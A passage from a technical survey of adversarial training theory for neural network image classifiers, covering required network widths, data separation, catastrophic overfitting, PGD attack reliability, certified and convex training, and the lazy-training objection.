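$$M_0=\mathrm{poly}\Big(d,\;(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\Big)$$

above which adversarial training reaches an attack loss of at most ε in some round, with high probability over the random start. The distance R, which sets the number of training steps, is itself a polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ).

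### What the polynomial width amounts to

The theorem's width is polynomial in n and d when γ is fixed, but the proof does not give a usable width. Zhang and colleagues bound the coefficients of q by a number of order 2^(6D)/γ. Substituting the formula for D gives

$$2^{6D}\approx\left(\frac{48n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{100/\gamma}$$

With γ = 1.38, the power is about 72. The table gives values calculated from the proof's upper bounds for δ = √(3/2), ρ = 0.05, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, with unspecified constants set to 1. Zhang and colleagues do not report these values.

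| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Separability γ | δ(δ − 2ρ) | 1.38 |
| Degree of q | (24/γ) ln(48n/ε) | 296 |
| Coefficients of q | 2^(6D)/γ | 2^1,776, or about 10^535 |
| First term in the width | n⁸ | 4 × 10^37 |
| Largest term in the width, if R is 10^535 | (R²/ε)^24 | more than 10^25,000 |

Tighter estimates would probably shrink these numbers a great deal, since the proof is meant only to give a polynomial bound and uses crude estimates in several places. But the n⁸ term does not depend on the polynomial q, and it alone exceeds the width of any network anyone could build.

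At these values the polynomial bound is larger than the factor of 10^3,073 in the quadratic ReLU bound, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the constant in the quadratic ReLU bound may also be exponential in d. The newer theorem scales better with d. If d doubles while γ stays the same, the older factor is squared, whereas the newer width grows by at most a fixed multiple. But doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound on the coefficients by about 10^22.

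Smaller separations make the bounds much worse. If the closest two inputs are 0.2 apart and ρ is still 0.05, γ falls to 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02, and the degree bound rises from 296 to about 20,000. Zhang and colleagues call this exponential dependence on 1/γ the main open problem. Ordinary training needs a width polynomial in 1/γ, so they would expect the width required for robust training to approach that as ρ goes to zero. The width they derive does not, because with ρ = 0 and δ = 0.2, γ is still only 0.04 and the degree bound is about 10,000.

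A better polynomial may not be enough, because an older lower bound shows that no polynomial of much lower degree approximates the sign function as well. But that bound is for a step in the middle of the interval. The step in this proof can lie near the end, where polynomials can change faster, so some improvement may be possible. Zhang and colleagues suspect that progress will require a better understanding of what over-parameterised networks can express.

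### Are real training sets separated?

The theorem requires a minimum distance between all pairs of training inputs, including pairs with the same label. Robust fitting itself only requires inputs with different labels to be apart. The stronger condition comes from how f* is constructed. If two identical images both have label 1, each contributes a bump of height 1, so f* outputs 2 instead of 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would still be right, but the theorem's loss is zero only when the output equals the label.

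Exact duplicates are easy to handle, because one bump can serve both images. But if two nearly identical images with the same label are less than 2ρ apart, γ is negative, and a single such pair among 50,000 photographs makes the theorem inapplicable. A network may still be able to fit both images robustly.

To support the assumption, Zhang and colleagues plot the Euclidean distance from each of 500 randomly sampled CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Apart from what they call "probably a very small fraction", none of these distances is very small. However, the theorem depends on the closest pair in the whole training set, which a sample of 500 can easily miss. If 50 of the 50,000 images had a very close neighbour, the sample would miss all 50 about 60% of the time.

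They suggest excluding the few images that are too close together and counting them as errors. If 0.1% of the images were excluded, the robust error would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. This seems reasonable in practice, but the theorem then covers only training on the remaining images.

Distances between classes have better support. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) used exact nearest-neighbour search to measure the max-norm distance from each training image to the closest training image of another class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a restricted version of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times the perturbation radii usual in experiments. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a separation of 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual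 radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. The perturbation balls around differently labelled images do not overlap, so a robust function exists.

These measurements do not establish the theorem's assumption, because they leave out pairs within a class and use a different norm. Two images at a max-norm distance of 0.212 could differ in only one coordinate. Dividing CIFAR-10 images by √3,072, so that none is longer than 1, would shrink the Euclidean distance between two such images to about 0.004. After the same rescaling, a max-norm ball of radius 8/255 reaches a Euclidean distance of 0.031 from its centre. Real image pairs differ in many coordinates and are much further apart than this, but the max-norm figures alone don't show that.

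Outside image classification, inputs with different labels can be almost identical. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 non-image datasets and found that in eight of them, every pair of differently labelled examples was separated. The other five contained very similar examples with different labels, and separating the classes would have required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. The paper counted distances as small as about 10⁻⁵ as separation, so even a separated dataset may not tolerate perturbations of a useful size.

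### How large must a robust network be if its weights can be anything?

The huge widths above could come from robust fitting itself, from the need to stay near the random start, or from the proof. Capacity results help separate these possibilities because they concern how large a network must be when its weights can take any values.

Gao and colleagues measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way using two labels. Some networks with a VC dimension of order n ln n can fit any n examples in the ordinary sense. Gao and colleagues proved that any class that can robustly fit every set of n examples whose perturbation balls do not meet has a VC dimension of at least order nd.

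The proof places d points close to a centre, one in each coordinate direction. However these points are labelled, a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones. Two disjoint perturbation balls can then lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane, one containing all the positive points and the other all the negative points. A function that fits both balls robustly therefore labels all d points correctly. With n balls, the same argument covers n/2 clusters of d points each, or about 77 million points for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

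Gao and colleagues conclude that greater width is "in some sense necessary". This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because VC dimension can grow as fast as the square of the number of parameters. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) point out in *The Cost of Robustness* that a VC dimension of order nd therefore implies only about √(nd) parameters, which is 12,000 in this example. The conclusion also applies only when the perturbation balls are almost as large as the separation permits.

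Kim and colleagues give sharper bounds for every radius. Let κ be the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs, so the perturbation balls around the closest such pair touch at κ = 1. The table gives how many parameters are always enough under the Euclidean norm, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a term of order d for the input weights. The result in the middle row allows the fit an arbitrarily small error.

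| Range of κ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---:|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) κ^(1/2) |
| from there to 1 | n d² κ⁴ |

In the first range, robust fitting and ordinary fitting both need about √n parameters. For larger radii, Kim and colleagues prove that some datasets require a first hidden layer with at least κ² · min(n − 1, d) units. With d = 3,072, κ = 0.5 and n > d, this bound is 768 units. Width matters partly because a network whose first layer has k units depends on the input only through k weighted sums of its coordinates. If k is smaller than d, some changes to the input leave all those sums unchanged, so the network's output stays the same.

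The whole network can still be quite narrow. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, prove that a width of d + 6 is enough for every feasible radius if the network is deep enough. For widths below d, they show that logarithmic growth of the width in n is necessary and sufficient to keep the radius from shrinking as the dataset grows, whereas ordinary fitting needs only a constant width.

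Neither result is very informative about networks of practical size. For CIFAR-10, the network of width d + 6 would have a depth of order nd, or about 150 million layers. The lower bound has a large constant, so with 50,000 examples it rules out only widths of 1 and 2, even at the largest radius.

With the values used earlier, δ = √(3/2), ρ = 0.05, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, κ is about 0.08 if the closest pair has different labels. The capacity upper bound of Kim and colleagues is then about 20 million parameters and their lower bound about 60,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The construction near the random start is estimated to need more than 10^25,000 hidden units, so robust fitting alone does not explain the enormous width. Current bounds do not settle whether the polynomial construction misses a much narrower robust network near the start, or whether staying near the start requires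 a very large width.

Nobody has shown that training finds the small networks whose weights are chosen freely. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) makes this point about ordinary fitting. Its networks store labels in the binary digits of very precise numbers and may be sensitive to rounding errors. Whether gradient descent can find networks of similar size remains open.

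### Smoothness and new data

Another argument for large networks concerns the smoothness of the fitted function. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. If such a function outputs 1 at a training input, the output stays positive within a distance of 1/L.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it. In the form given by *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a network with P parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

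$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

For CIFAR-10 dimensions, nd is about 150 million. If we ignore constant factors, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55, and a Lipschitz constant near 1 would require about 150 million parameters. The law assumes that the network's weights are not too large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the distribution, as with high-dimensional Gaussian data.

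The law does not show that robust fitting needs nd parameters. A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast the function changes everywhere, but a function that fits robustly can still change steeply between the perturbation balls. If two balls with labels 1 and −1 are 0.001 apart, any function that fits both exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2,000.

Later work also shows how much the law depends on the data distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* argues that, for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that line of work gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for general bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains the Lipschitz constant. *Does Order Matter* also reports an extension of the original law from squared error to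 a broad family of losses, including common classification losses.

Networks may need to be much larger to be robust on new data than on their training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, show that mild over-parameterisation is enough for high robust training accuracy on well-separated data. But for some well-separated distributions, a constant gap between robust training and test performance remains unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension d. If the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension k, a size exponential in k is enough. This could explain robust overfitting, since practical networks may be large enough to fit the balls around the training points but too small to represent a classifier that is robust everywhere.

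Shi and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. They construct networks with a number of parameters proportional to n that have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and also do well on perturbed new data. They assume that the data are well separated and fairly clean, the radius is small, and the function that generates the labels is smooth. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues require one size of network to handle every well-separated distribution, including those with very irregular class boundaries. Both results concern which networks exist, not which one adversarial training will find.

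## Does a low loss against the training attack mean a low worst-case loss?

The convergence theorems for wide networks do not show that a low loss against the training attack means a low worst-case loss. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues compares the attack loss during training with the worst-case loss of the comparison weights W*, and does not include the trained network's own worst-case loss.

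The definitions of Gao and colleagues allow an "attack" that returns every input unchanged. The theorems still hold for this attack, but they then prove only that ordinary gradient descent reaches a low loss on the unchanged training inputs. Networks trained this way are usually easy to attack.

A better attack gives a better guarantee. If the attack loss is always within ζ of the worst-case loss, then

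$$\min_t L_*(W_t)\;\le\;L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon+\zeta$$

If the attack is exact, ζ is zero and the theorem bounds the worst-case loss directly. But neither paper bounds ζ for PGD. Gao and colleagues remark that the theorem guarantees that PGD cannot successfully attack a network trained with PGD. That is a fair reading, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other attack.

These theorems assume only that the attack keeps the perturbed input within the ball, and they prove nothing about how good the attack is. Later papers have misdescribed them. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) says that the earlier work "assumes oracle access to optimal attack vectors", although it describes the work correctly elsewhere. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) credits the same theorems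 with showing that the attack is nearly optimal.

### When the training attack stops working

The gap matters in practice because strong attacks take a lot of computation. Ten-step PGD needs ten gradients with respect to the input for every weight update, while the fast gradient sign method needs one. Training against the single-step attack often works for a while and then fails abruptly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes vulnerable to stronger attacks, and this can happen even on the images it was trained on, unlike robust overfitting, which is a failure on new images.

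In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the single-step attack with a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 20, accuracy against 10-step PGD on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network stayed robust to the single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same end state in 2017 in the wide network they trained against the single-step attack.

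A single-step attack can fail when the loss doesn't keep rising linearly along the step. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original input, rises to 1.1 halfway to the edge of the ball and falls to 0.05 at the edge. One full-length step jumps over the peak and returns a point with a lower loss than the original input. An attack with shorter steps finds the peak. Training only on the point at the edge doesn't penalise the high loss at the peak.

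*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples, meaning attack points at which the loss has gone down. A few appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevented it in the experiments.

Pan tracked the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0. Pan concludes that the training attack had become ineffective and that the network was in effect training on clean data. This is close to the case where the attack leaves inputs unchanged, in which the convergence theorems still hold.

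The training loss can barely change while the network loses much of its robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, recomputing the single-step attack along the way. The attack loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness to PGD fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent on the attack loss therefore does little to push the weights back.

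This measurement is more convincing than Pan's explanation of why the weights move. Pan treats the movement as random drift with no persistent direction, but also says that the drift does have a persistent direction in plain single-step training, which is the case measured here.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation. A backdoored network has learned to react to a particular pattern, called a trigger. On this view, the single-step perturbation acts as the trigger, and the network learns to recognise it instead of becoming robust to it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on relatively few input coordinates. These accounts describe different aspects of the failure and may all be partly right.

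According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the single-step attack from a random point can prevent the collapse. But in a control run for the 2025 paper on gradient concentration, a single-step training method with a random start and an extra smoothing penalty still collapsed on one of three random seeds.

Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD drops on validation images. Combined with a training method designed for it, this prevented the collapse in every run, but resets did not rescue plain single-step training. Deciding when to reset also requires testing the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

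### How many adversarial examples does PGD miss?

PGD is much more reliable than a single-step attack, but it still needs enough steps. Mianjy and Arora trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Training with 2 attack steps gave a robust test accuracy of 20.1%, compared with 34.2% for 4 steps and 48.9% for 16. Using 32 steps made no further difference. Pan also found that a collapsed network had a robust accuracy of 86% against 3-step PGD, although 10-step PGD could easily defeat it.

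An exact check can show what even a good attack misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a problem with linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output h then satisfies

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le ua,\quad h\le z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

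The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A solver can search over the values of a and the permitted inputs until it finds a misclassified input or proves that none exists.

Exact verification is NP-hard, and the number of on/off combinations can double with each undecided unit. But many units cannot switch within a small ball, so the solver can ignore them. Tjeng and colleagues verified two small MNIST networks on the full test set in about 10 hours each on eight processor cores. The table lists the networks for which they determined whether each test image was vulnerable. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images the network classified correctly without an attack.

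| Network and training | Radius | Error without attack | PGD error | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, trained with PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, trained on an upper bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, trained on an upper bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, trained on an upper bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
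| Convolutional, trained on an upper bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD estimates the total error well at the smallest radius but becomes less reliable as the radius grows. It was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball.

Only the first network in the table was trained with PGD, so these results are limited evidence of how well networks learn to evade the attack used to train them. The results also come from test images, and the miss rate could be higher on training images because training repeatedly adjusts the network to PGD on those images.

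Exact checks are also harder on adversarially trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. The network trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss averaged 121 undecided units and 3.5 seconds of verification per image. The network trained with PGD averaged 546 undecided units and 136 seconds. Some images reached the 20-minute limit, so the PGD-trained network's exact error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

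For larger networks, the usual comparison is with AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks. One CIFAR-10 model in the 2025 paper on gradient concentration had 56.12% accuracy against 50-step PGD, the highest of any method in that benchmark. It had 49.62% against AutoAttack, below another method's 50.10%. Accuracy against AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find more errors.

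### A convergence guarantee for PGD

Mianjy and Arora tried to close the gap by proving that the attack works. They studied two-layer binary classifiers with leaky ReLU units, which output z when z is positive and αz otherwise, with α between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed at ±κ.

They start by changing what the attack maximises. Training uses the logistic loss of the margin z, and for the attack they reflect this loss:

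$$\mathrm{loss}_-(z)=-\mathrm{loss}(-z)=-\ln(1+e^z)$$

Both losses rise as the margin falls, so they are highest at the same point. But at a margin of 5, where the network is confidently right, the ordinary loss has a slope of about −0.007 and the reflected loss about −0.993. An attack that follows the raw gradient therefore takes a much smaller first step on the ordinary loss than on the reflected one.

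On a network trained normally to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, Euclidean PGD gave a test error of 0.3% with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Reflecting the loss made no difference to the fast gradient sign method, which does not use the size of the gradient, and little difference to training a deep network on CIFAR-10.

The theorem covers only attacks that succeed by a clear margin. A permitted point x* is a β-effective attack if the network's margin there is at most −β‖W‖. Dividing by the length of the weights in this way stops a network from changing the definition by scaling its hidden weights up or down. Write p(x′) for the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label at x′. Mianjy and Arora's Theorem 3.2 states that if x* is β-effective and

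$$\beta\;\ge\;2\rho(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m$$

then PGD on the reflected loss, with step size η at most 1/(κ²m‖W‖²), finds in T steps a point $x_A$ for which

$$p(x^*)\;\le\;2\,p(x_A)+\frac{4\rho^2}{\eta T}$$

The last term shrinks as 1/T. For example, with κ = 1/√m, ‖W‖ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the term takes 1,000 steps to fall to 0.1, far more than the usual 7 to 40.

Because of the factor of 2, the theorem does not guarantee a successful attack. Even if p(x*) is 1, it guarantees only a lower bound on $p(x_A)$ that approaches 1/2. But it can rule out β-effective attacks. If $p(x_A)$ is below 0.2 and the last term is at most 0.1, then p(x*) is below 0.5, whereas any β-effective attack would make it more than 0.5. Mianjy and Arora use the theorem to rule out such attacks, together with a separate convergence theorem for training on linearly separable data.

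The proof resembles the regret bound, with the roles of inputs and weights exchanged. It tracks the distance from the attack's current point to x*. For a fixed set of active units, the network is linear in its input, so the gradient at the current point predicts the output at x*. Units that switch on or off between the two points introduce an error, which the condition on β limits to at most half the margin by which x* succeeds.

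That condition is very restrictive. The proof also shows that the margin can change by at most ρκ√m‖W‖ between the original input and any point in the ball, so if the network classifies the original input correctly, the margin cannot fall below −ρκ√m‖W‖. With α = 0.1, a β-effective attack needs a margin of −1.8ρκ√m‖W‖ or less, which is impossible for such an input. For any slope α up to 1/2, the theorem covers no attack on a correctly classified input. It is informative only when the units are closer to linear, and the condition disappears at α = 1, where the network is a linear classifier.

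Mianjy and Arora also show that β can be as small as one likes if κ is small enough. But the network's output is proportional to κ, so this shrinks the output and β together, and the restriction on the slope remains. They acknowledge that the ordinary case, β = 0, is open for nonlinear networks, because PGD may take arbitrarily long to find an attack that only just changes the label.

### Training on an upper bound

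Certified training avoids the need for a good attack. It replaces the worst-case loss with an upper bound that a program can compute, so that

$$L_A(W)\;\le\;L_*(W)\;\le\;\overline{L}(W)$$

A low $\overline{L}$ guarantees a low worst-case loss, but a low $L_A$ does so only if the attack is known to be close to exact.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute such a bound. It computes a range of possible values for each unit in turn. Under the max norm, the input to hidden unit r can change by at most ρ‖w_r‖₁, which gives the unit's range. The method then combines these ranges in the next layer as if each unit could reach its worst value independently.

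Interval arithmetic can be very pessimistic. Suppose two identical hidden units have output weights of 1 and −1. If a perturbation can move each unit's value between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the sum of their contributions, although the contributions always cancel.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (not the group that proposed the stationarity criterion) proved that training on this bound can converge. They study a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian weights, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that no two perturbed inputs from different examples can point in the same direction. Because the bound is an explicit function of the weights, training doesn't depend on an attack whose perturbations could jump between rounds, and the kernel argument for ordinary training works again. The bound on the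 loss shrinks geometrically, and every training example is eventually certified, meaning that no permitted perturbation changes its predicted label.

The proof needs a small radius as well as a large width. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix at the start and p the allowed probability of failure. Up to constants, the steps of the proof require

$$\rho<\frac{p^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}n^4},\qquad m\ge\left(\frac{d^{1.5}n^4}{p^2\lambda_0^2-\rho\,d^{2.5}n^4}\right)^2$$

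The printed theorem differs slightly from its proof, for instance with a plus sign where the proof has a minus. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels each and p = 0.1, the limit on the radius is about 10⁻¹⁶ if the constants are 1. This uses λ₀ = d/2, which is about the largest value possible when pixels run from 0 to 1. Even with a radius of zero, the required width is about 10²⁶.

Extra width cannot remove the limit on the radius, because it loosens the bound at the start of training. In the real network, the contributions of units with random signs largely cancel, but interval arithmetic adds up their worst cases, and the total grows like √m. For example, with 784 pixels, a radius of 0.1 and 10,000 hidden units, the true output on a typical digit is of order 10, but the lower bound on the margin is about −3,100. Quadrupling the number of units would double the size of that bound. Width also gives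 training more time before the kernel changes too much, but that time grows like √m too, so it only offsets the looser bound.

Gao and colleagues say that their convergence analysis extends to certified training. This would need comparison weights close to initialisation with a low certified loss. These are hard to find because small changes to the weights leave the wide ranges in place.

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with up to 80,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits 2 and 5. At a radius of 0.04 the certified training error remained far from zero, and at larger radii it approached 50%, the rate for random guessing. They see this as consistent with their theorem, and it is, but the theorem applies only at tiny radii and so does not predict failure at 0.04. The experiment also used a fixed radius, whereas practitioners usually raise it gradually from zero.

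### Convex training

A different upper bound allows training without gradient descent from a random start. This bound builds on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen about ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on large weights. Each hidden unit is active on some training inputs and inactive on the rest. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training data is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen include every possible pattern in one large convex problem, whose solution gives the best possible network. That network needs at most n + 1 hidden units.

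Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, extended this to adversarial training by requiring each unit to keep the same pattern throughout every perturbation ball. The network is then linear within each ball. If $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to the input in the ball around $x_i$, the worst-case hinge loss (which is max(0, 1 − z) for a margin z) is

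$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\langle g_i,x_i\rangle+\rho\|g_i\|_1\big)$$

This is the exact formula for a linear classifier under the max norm, applied separately in each ball. The resulting problem is convex and involves no attack. Its minimum value includes the exact worst-case loss of the network that attains it, but a network whose units switch inside a ball may do better, so the minimum is only an upper bound on the best achievable value.

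The main difficulty is the number of patterns. For data of rank r, the known bound for ordinary training is 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, and robust training can need more patterns. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and r = 3,072, the bound is about 10^5,060. Bai and colleagues therefore sample a small number of patterns at random. The certificate still holds, because the sampled units must keep their patterns throughout each ball, but training is no longer guaranteed to find the best network.

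In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) prove that, for ordinary training with a number of sampled patterns proportional to n, one more random pattern is unlikely to improve the result. They acknowledge that this does not directly bound the distance from the true optimum. They also give a faster solver, whose computation per iteration on the sampled problem for ordinary training grows with n²d².

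In small experiments on 600 reduced CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with at most 72 hidden units, robust convex training reached an objective of 0.65, compared with 0.82 for gradient descent with PGD. Its test accuracy under PGD was also higher, at 66.8% compared with 62.4%. So gradient descent had missed a better solution, even though the convex method searched a restricted set of networks. When Bai and colleagues used the convex method for ordinary training on the same data, the objective fell to 0.007, but accuracy under PGD was only 0.4%.

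On a medical dataset of 581 training examples with five features, the restriction worsened the objective more. The objective was 0.97 with the convex method and 0.70 with PGD training, although the two methods had similar accuracies under PGD. Some of the dataset's perturbation balls overlap.

Convex training does not explain why ordinary adversarial training works, because a random starting network is unlikely to satisfy its constraints. The convex method allows no hidden unit to switch on or off inside any of the n balls around the training examples. If a hidden unit has standard Gaussian weights and no offset, its input from a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a typical size of at most √3,072, or about 55. A perturbation of radius 8/255 can change that input by about 77, so more than 80% of such units switch somewhere inside the ball around that one image.

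## Do real networks stay close enough to their initial weights for these proofs to apply?

The convergence theorems for random starts need a network that fits the training data robustly and has weights close to the initial ones. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang and colleagues prove that, under one common definition of "close", no such network exists in high dimensions. (Lazy training means training in which the weights stay near their initial values.) This result is consistent with the existence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which allows the weights to move much further.

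### The lazy-training objection

Wang and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks with the common scaling (hidden weights of variance 1, output weights of ±1/√m) and inputs of length 1. They consider all networks in which no hidden unit has moved far from its start:

$$\|w_r-w_r(0)\|\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}\quad\text{for every unit } r$$

Here C₀ is a constant that does not depend on the width or the input dimension. A typical unit moves about this far in the kernel argument for ordinary training.

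Their theorem concerns an input x that someone fixes before drawing the random weights. With high probability, one gradient step on the input,

$$x'=x+s\,\nabla_x f_W(x)$$

changes the sign of the output for every network in the region at once. The step size s is of order 1/d and the gradient has a length of order √d, so the perturbation has a length of order 1/√d. Constants aside, that is 0.036 for MNIST and 0.018 for CIFAR-10, or less than 4% of the input's length.

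Wang and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, every network in the region has a robust test error of at least 90% at a radius of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Adversarial training therefore cannot produce a robust network if the weights stay in this region, however it chooses them.

This conclusion is stated for new data, but the theorem also applies to training inputs, because they too are fixed before the random draw. To keep the total failure probability over n inputs to at most p, it is enough for each to fail with probability at most p/n. The proof then needs the input dimension d to be at least about (ln(4n/p))². For 50,000 images and p = 0.01 this is 283, well below the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

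### Why a small step changes the answer

The cause is already present at the random start. In high dimension, a random network is very sensitive to its input compared with the size of its output. The output is a sum of m terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The gradient with respect to the input is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, again with random signs, and its length is about √(d/2), which is 19.8 for MNIST. A step of length t against the gradient lowers the output by about 19.8t, so a typical output reaches zero after a step of 0.71/19.8 = 0.036. For general d, this ratio is exactly 1/√d.

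The rest of the proof shows that training inside the region cannot change this much. It needs three bounds.

The output can change by at most C₀, because each of the m units contributes a change of at most (1/√m)(C₀/√m).

The gradient can shrink for two reasons. The movement of the weights changes it directly by at most C₀. It also switches some units on or off, but on a given input the number of switched units is at most

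$$C_0\sqrt m+\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(1/p)}{2}}$$

with probability 1 − p. The weight vectors of these units point in largely unrelated directions, so they change the gradient by only about √d times the square root of their share of all units.

Finally, the straight-line prediction holds only if the gradient stays nearly the same along the step. A fixed perturbation of length 1/√d switches a fraction of order 1/√d of the units, up to a logarithmic factor. Wang and colleagues use a net of points to extend this to all short perturbations, much as Zhang and colleagues do for the linearised network.

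These bounds are weak at ordinary sizes. With d = 784, m = 100,000, C₀ = 10 and p = 0.01, the initial gradient is about 19.8. At most about 3,600 units switch, which reduces the gradient by up to 5.3, and direct movement may remove another 10, leaving 4.5. The proof's bound on the output is 2√(ln(2/p)) + C₀, or 14.6, so bringing the output to zero could take a perturbation of 3.2, more than three times the length of the input. The guarantee becomes useful only when d is much larger, because the gradient grows with d and the bound on the output does not.

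The theorem also restricts the width:

$$\max\{d^{2.4},\,C_3\ln(1/p)\}\;\le\;m\;\le\;C_4\,e^{d^{0.24}}$$

If C₄ is 1, no width satisfies this for MNIST or CIFAR-10. The lower limit is about 9 million for MNIST and 230 million for CIFAR-10, while the upper limits are about 140 and 960. The two limits first meet when d is about 3 million. Wang and colleagues do not give the value of C₄, but it would have to exceed 60,000 for the theorem to cover any network on MNIST. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof, since the net used in the proof has to become finer as the network gets wider. Either way, the theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, so the evidence about networks people can train comes from the experiments.

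### How far must the weights move in practice?

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1. They shrank the images to vary the input dimension d between 25 and 784, and used 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units. In the first experiments they trained on unperturbed images and stopped if any unit left the permitted region. Every network had a test error below 1%, but the smallest one-step perturbation that changed a network's answer was proportional to 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. Allowing the units to move further made the necessary perturbation larger.

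They then trained with PGD and projected the weights back whenever they left the region. With 1,000 hidden units and a movement limit of 10/√m, or 0.316, the networks were robust below a perturbation radius of about 5/√d (0.18 for full-size images), and their robust test accuracy dropped to zero slightly above it.

The most informative experiment fixed the radius at 0.2 and varied the width m and the movement limit. Robust accuracy changed abruptly when the limit was about 25/√m. Below that value, accuracy quickly fell to zero, and slightly above it, PGD attacks never succeeded. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness "may require going beyond the lazy regime".

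The experiment measures only how large C₀ has to be for one task and one radius. It does not show that C₀ has to grow with the width, because the threshold of 25/√m shrinks at the same rate as the region in the theorem. Setting C₀ a little above 25 therefore puts the robust networks inside that region. Their presence there does not contradict the theorem, because the unspecified constant in front of 1/√d depends on C₀, and a radius of 0.2 is 5.6/√d.

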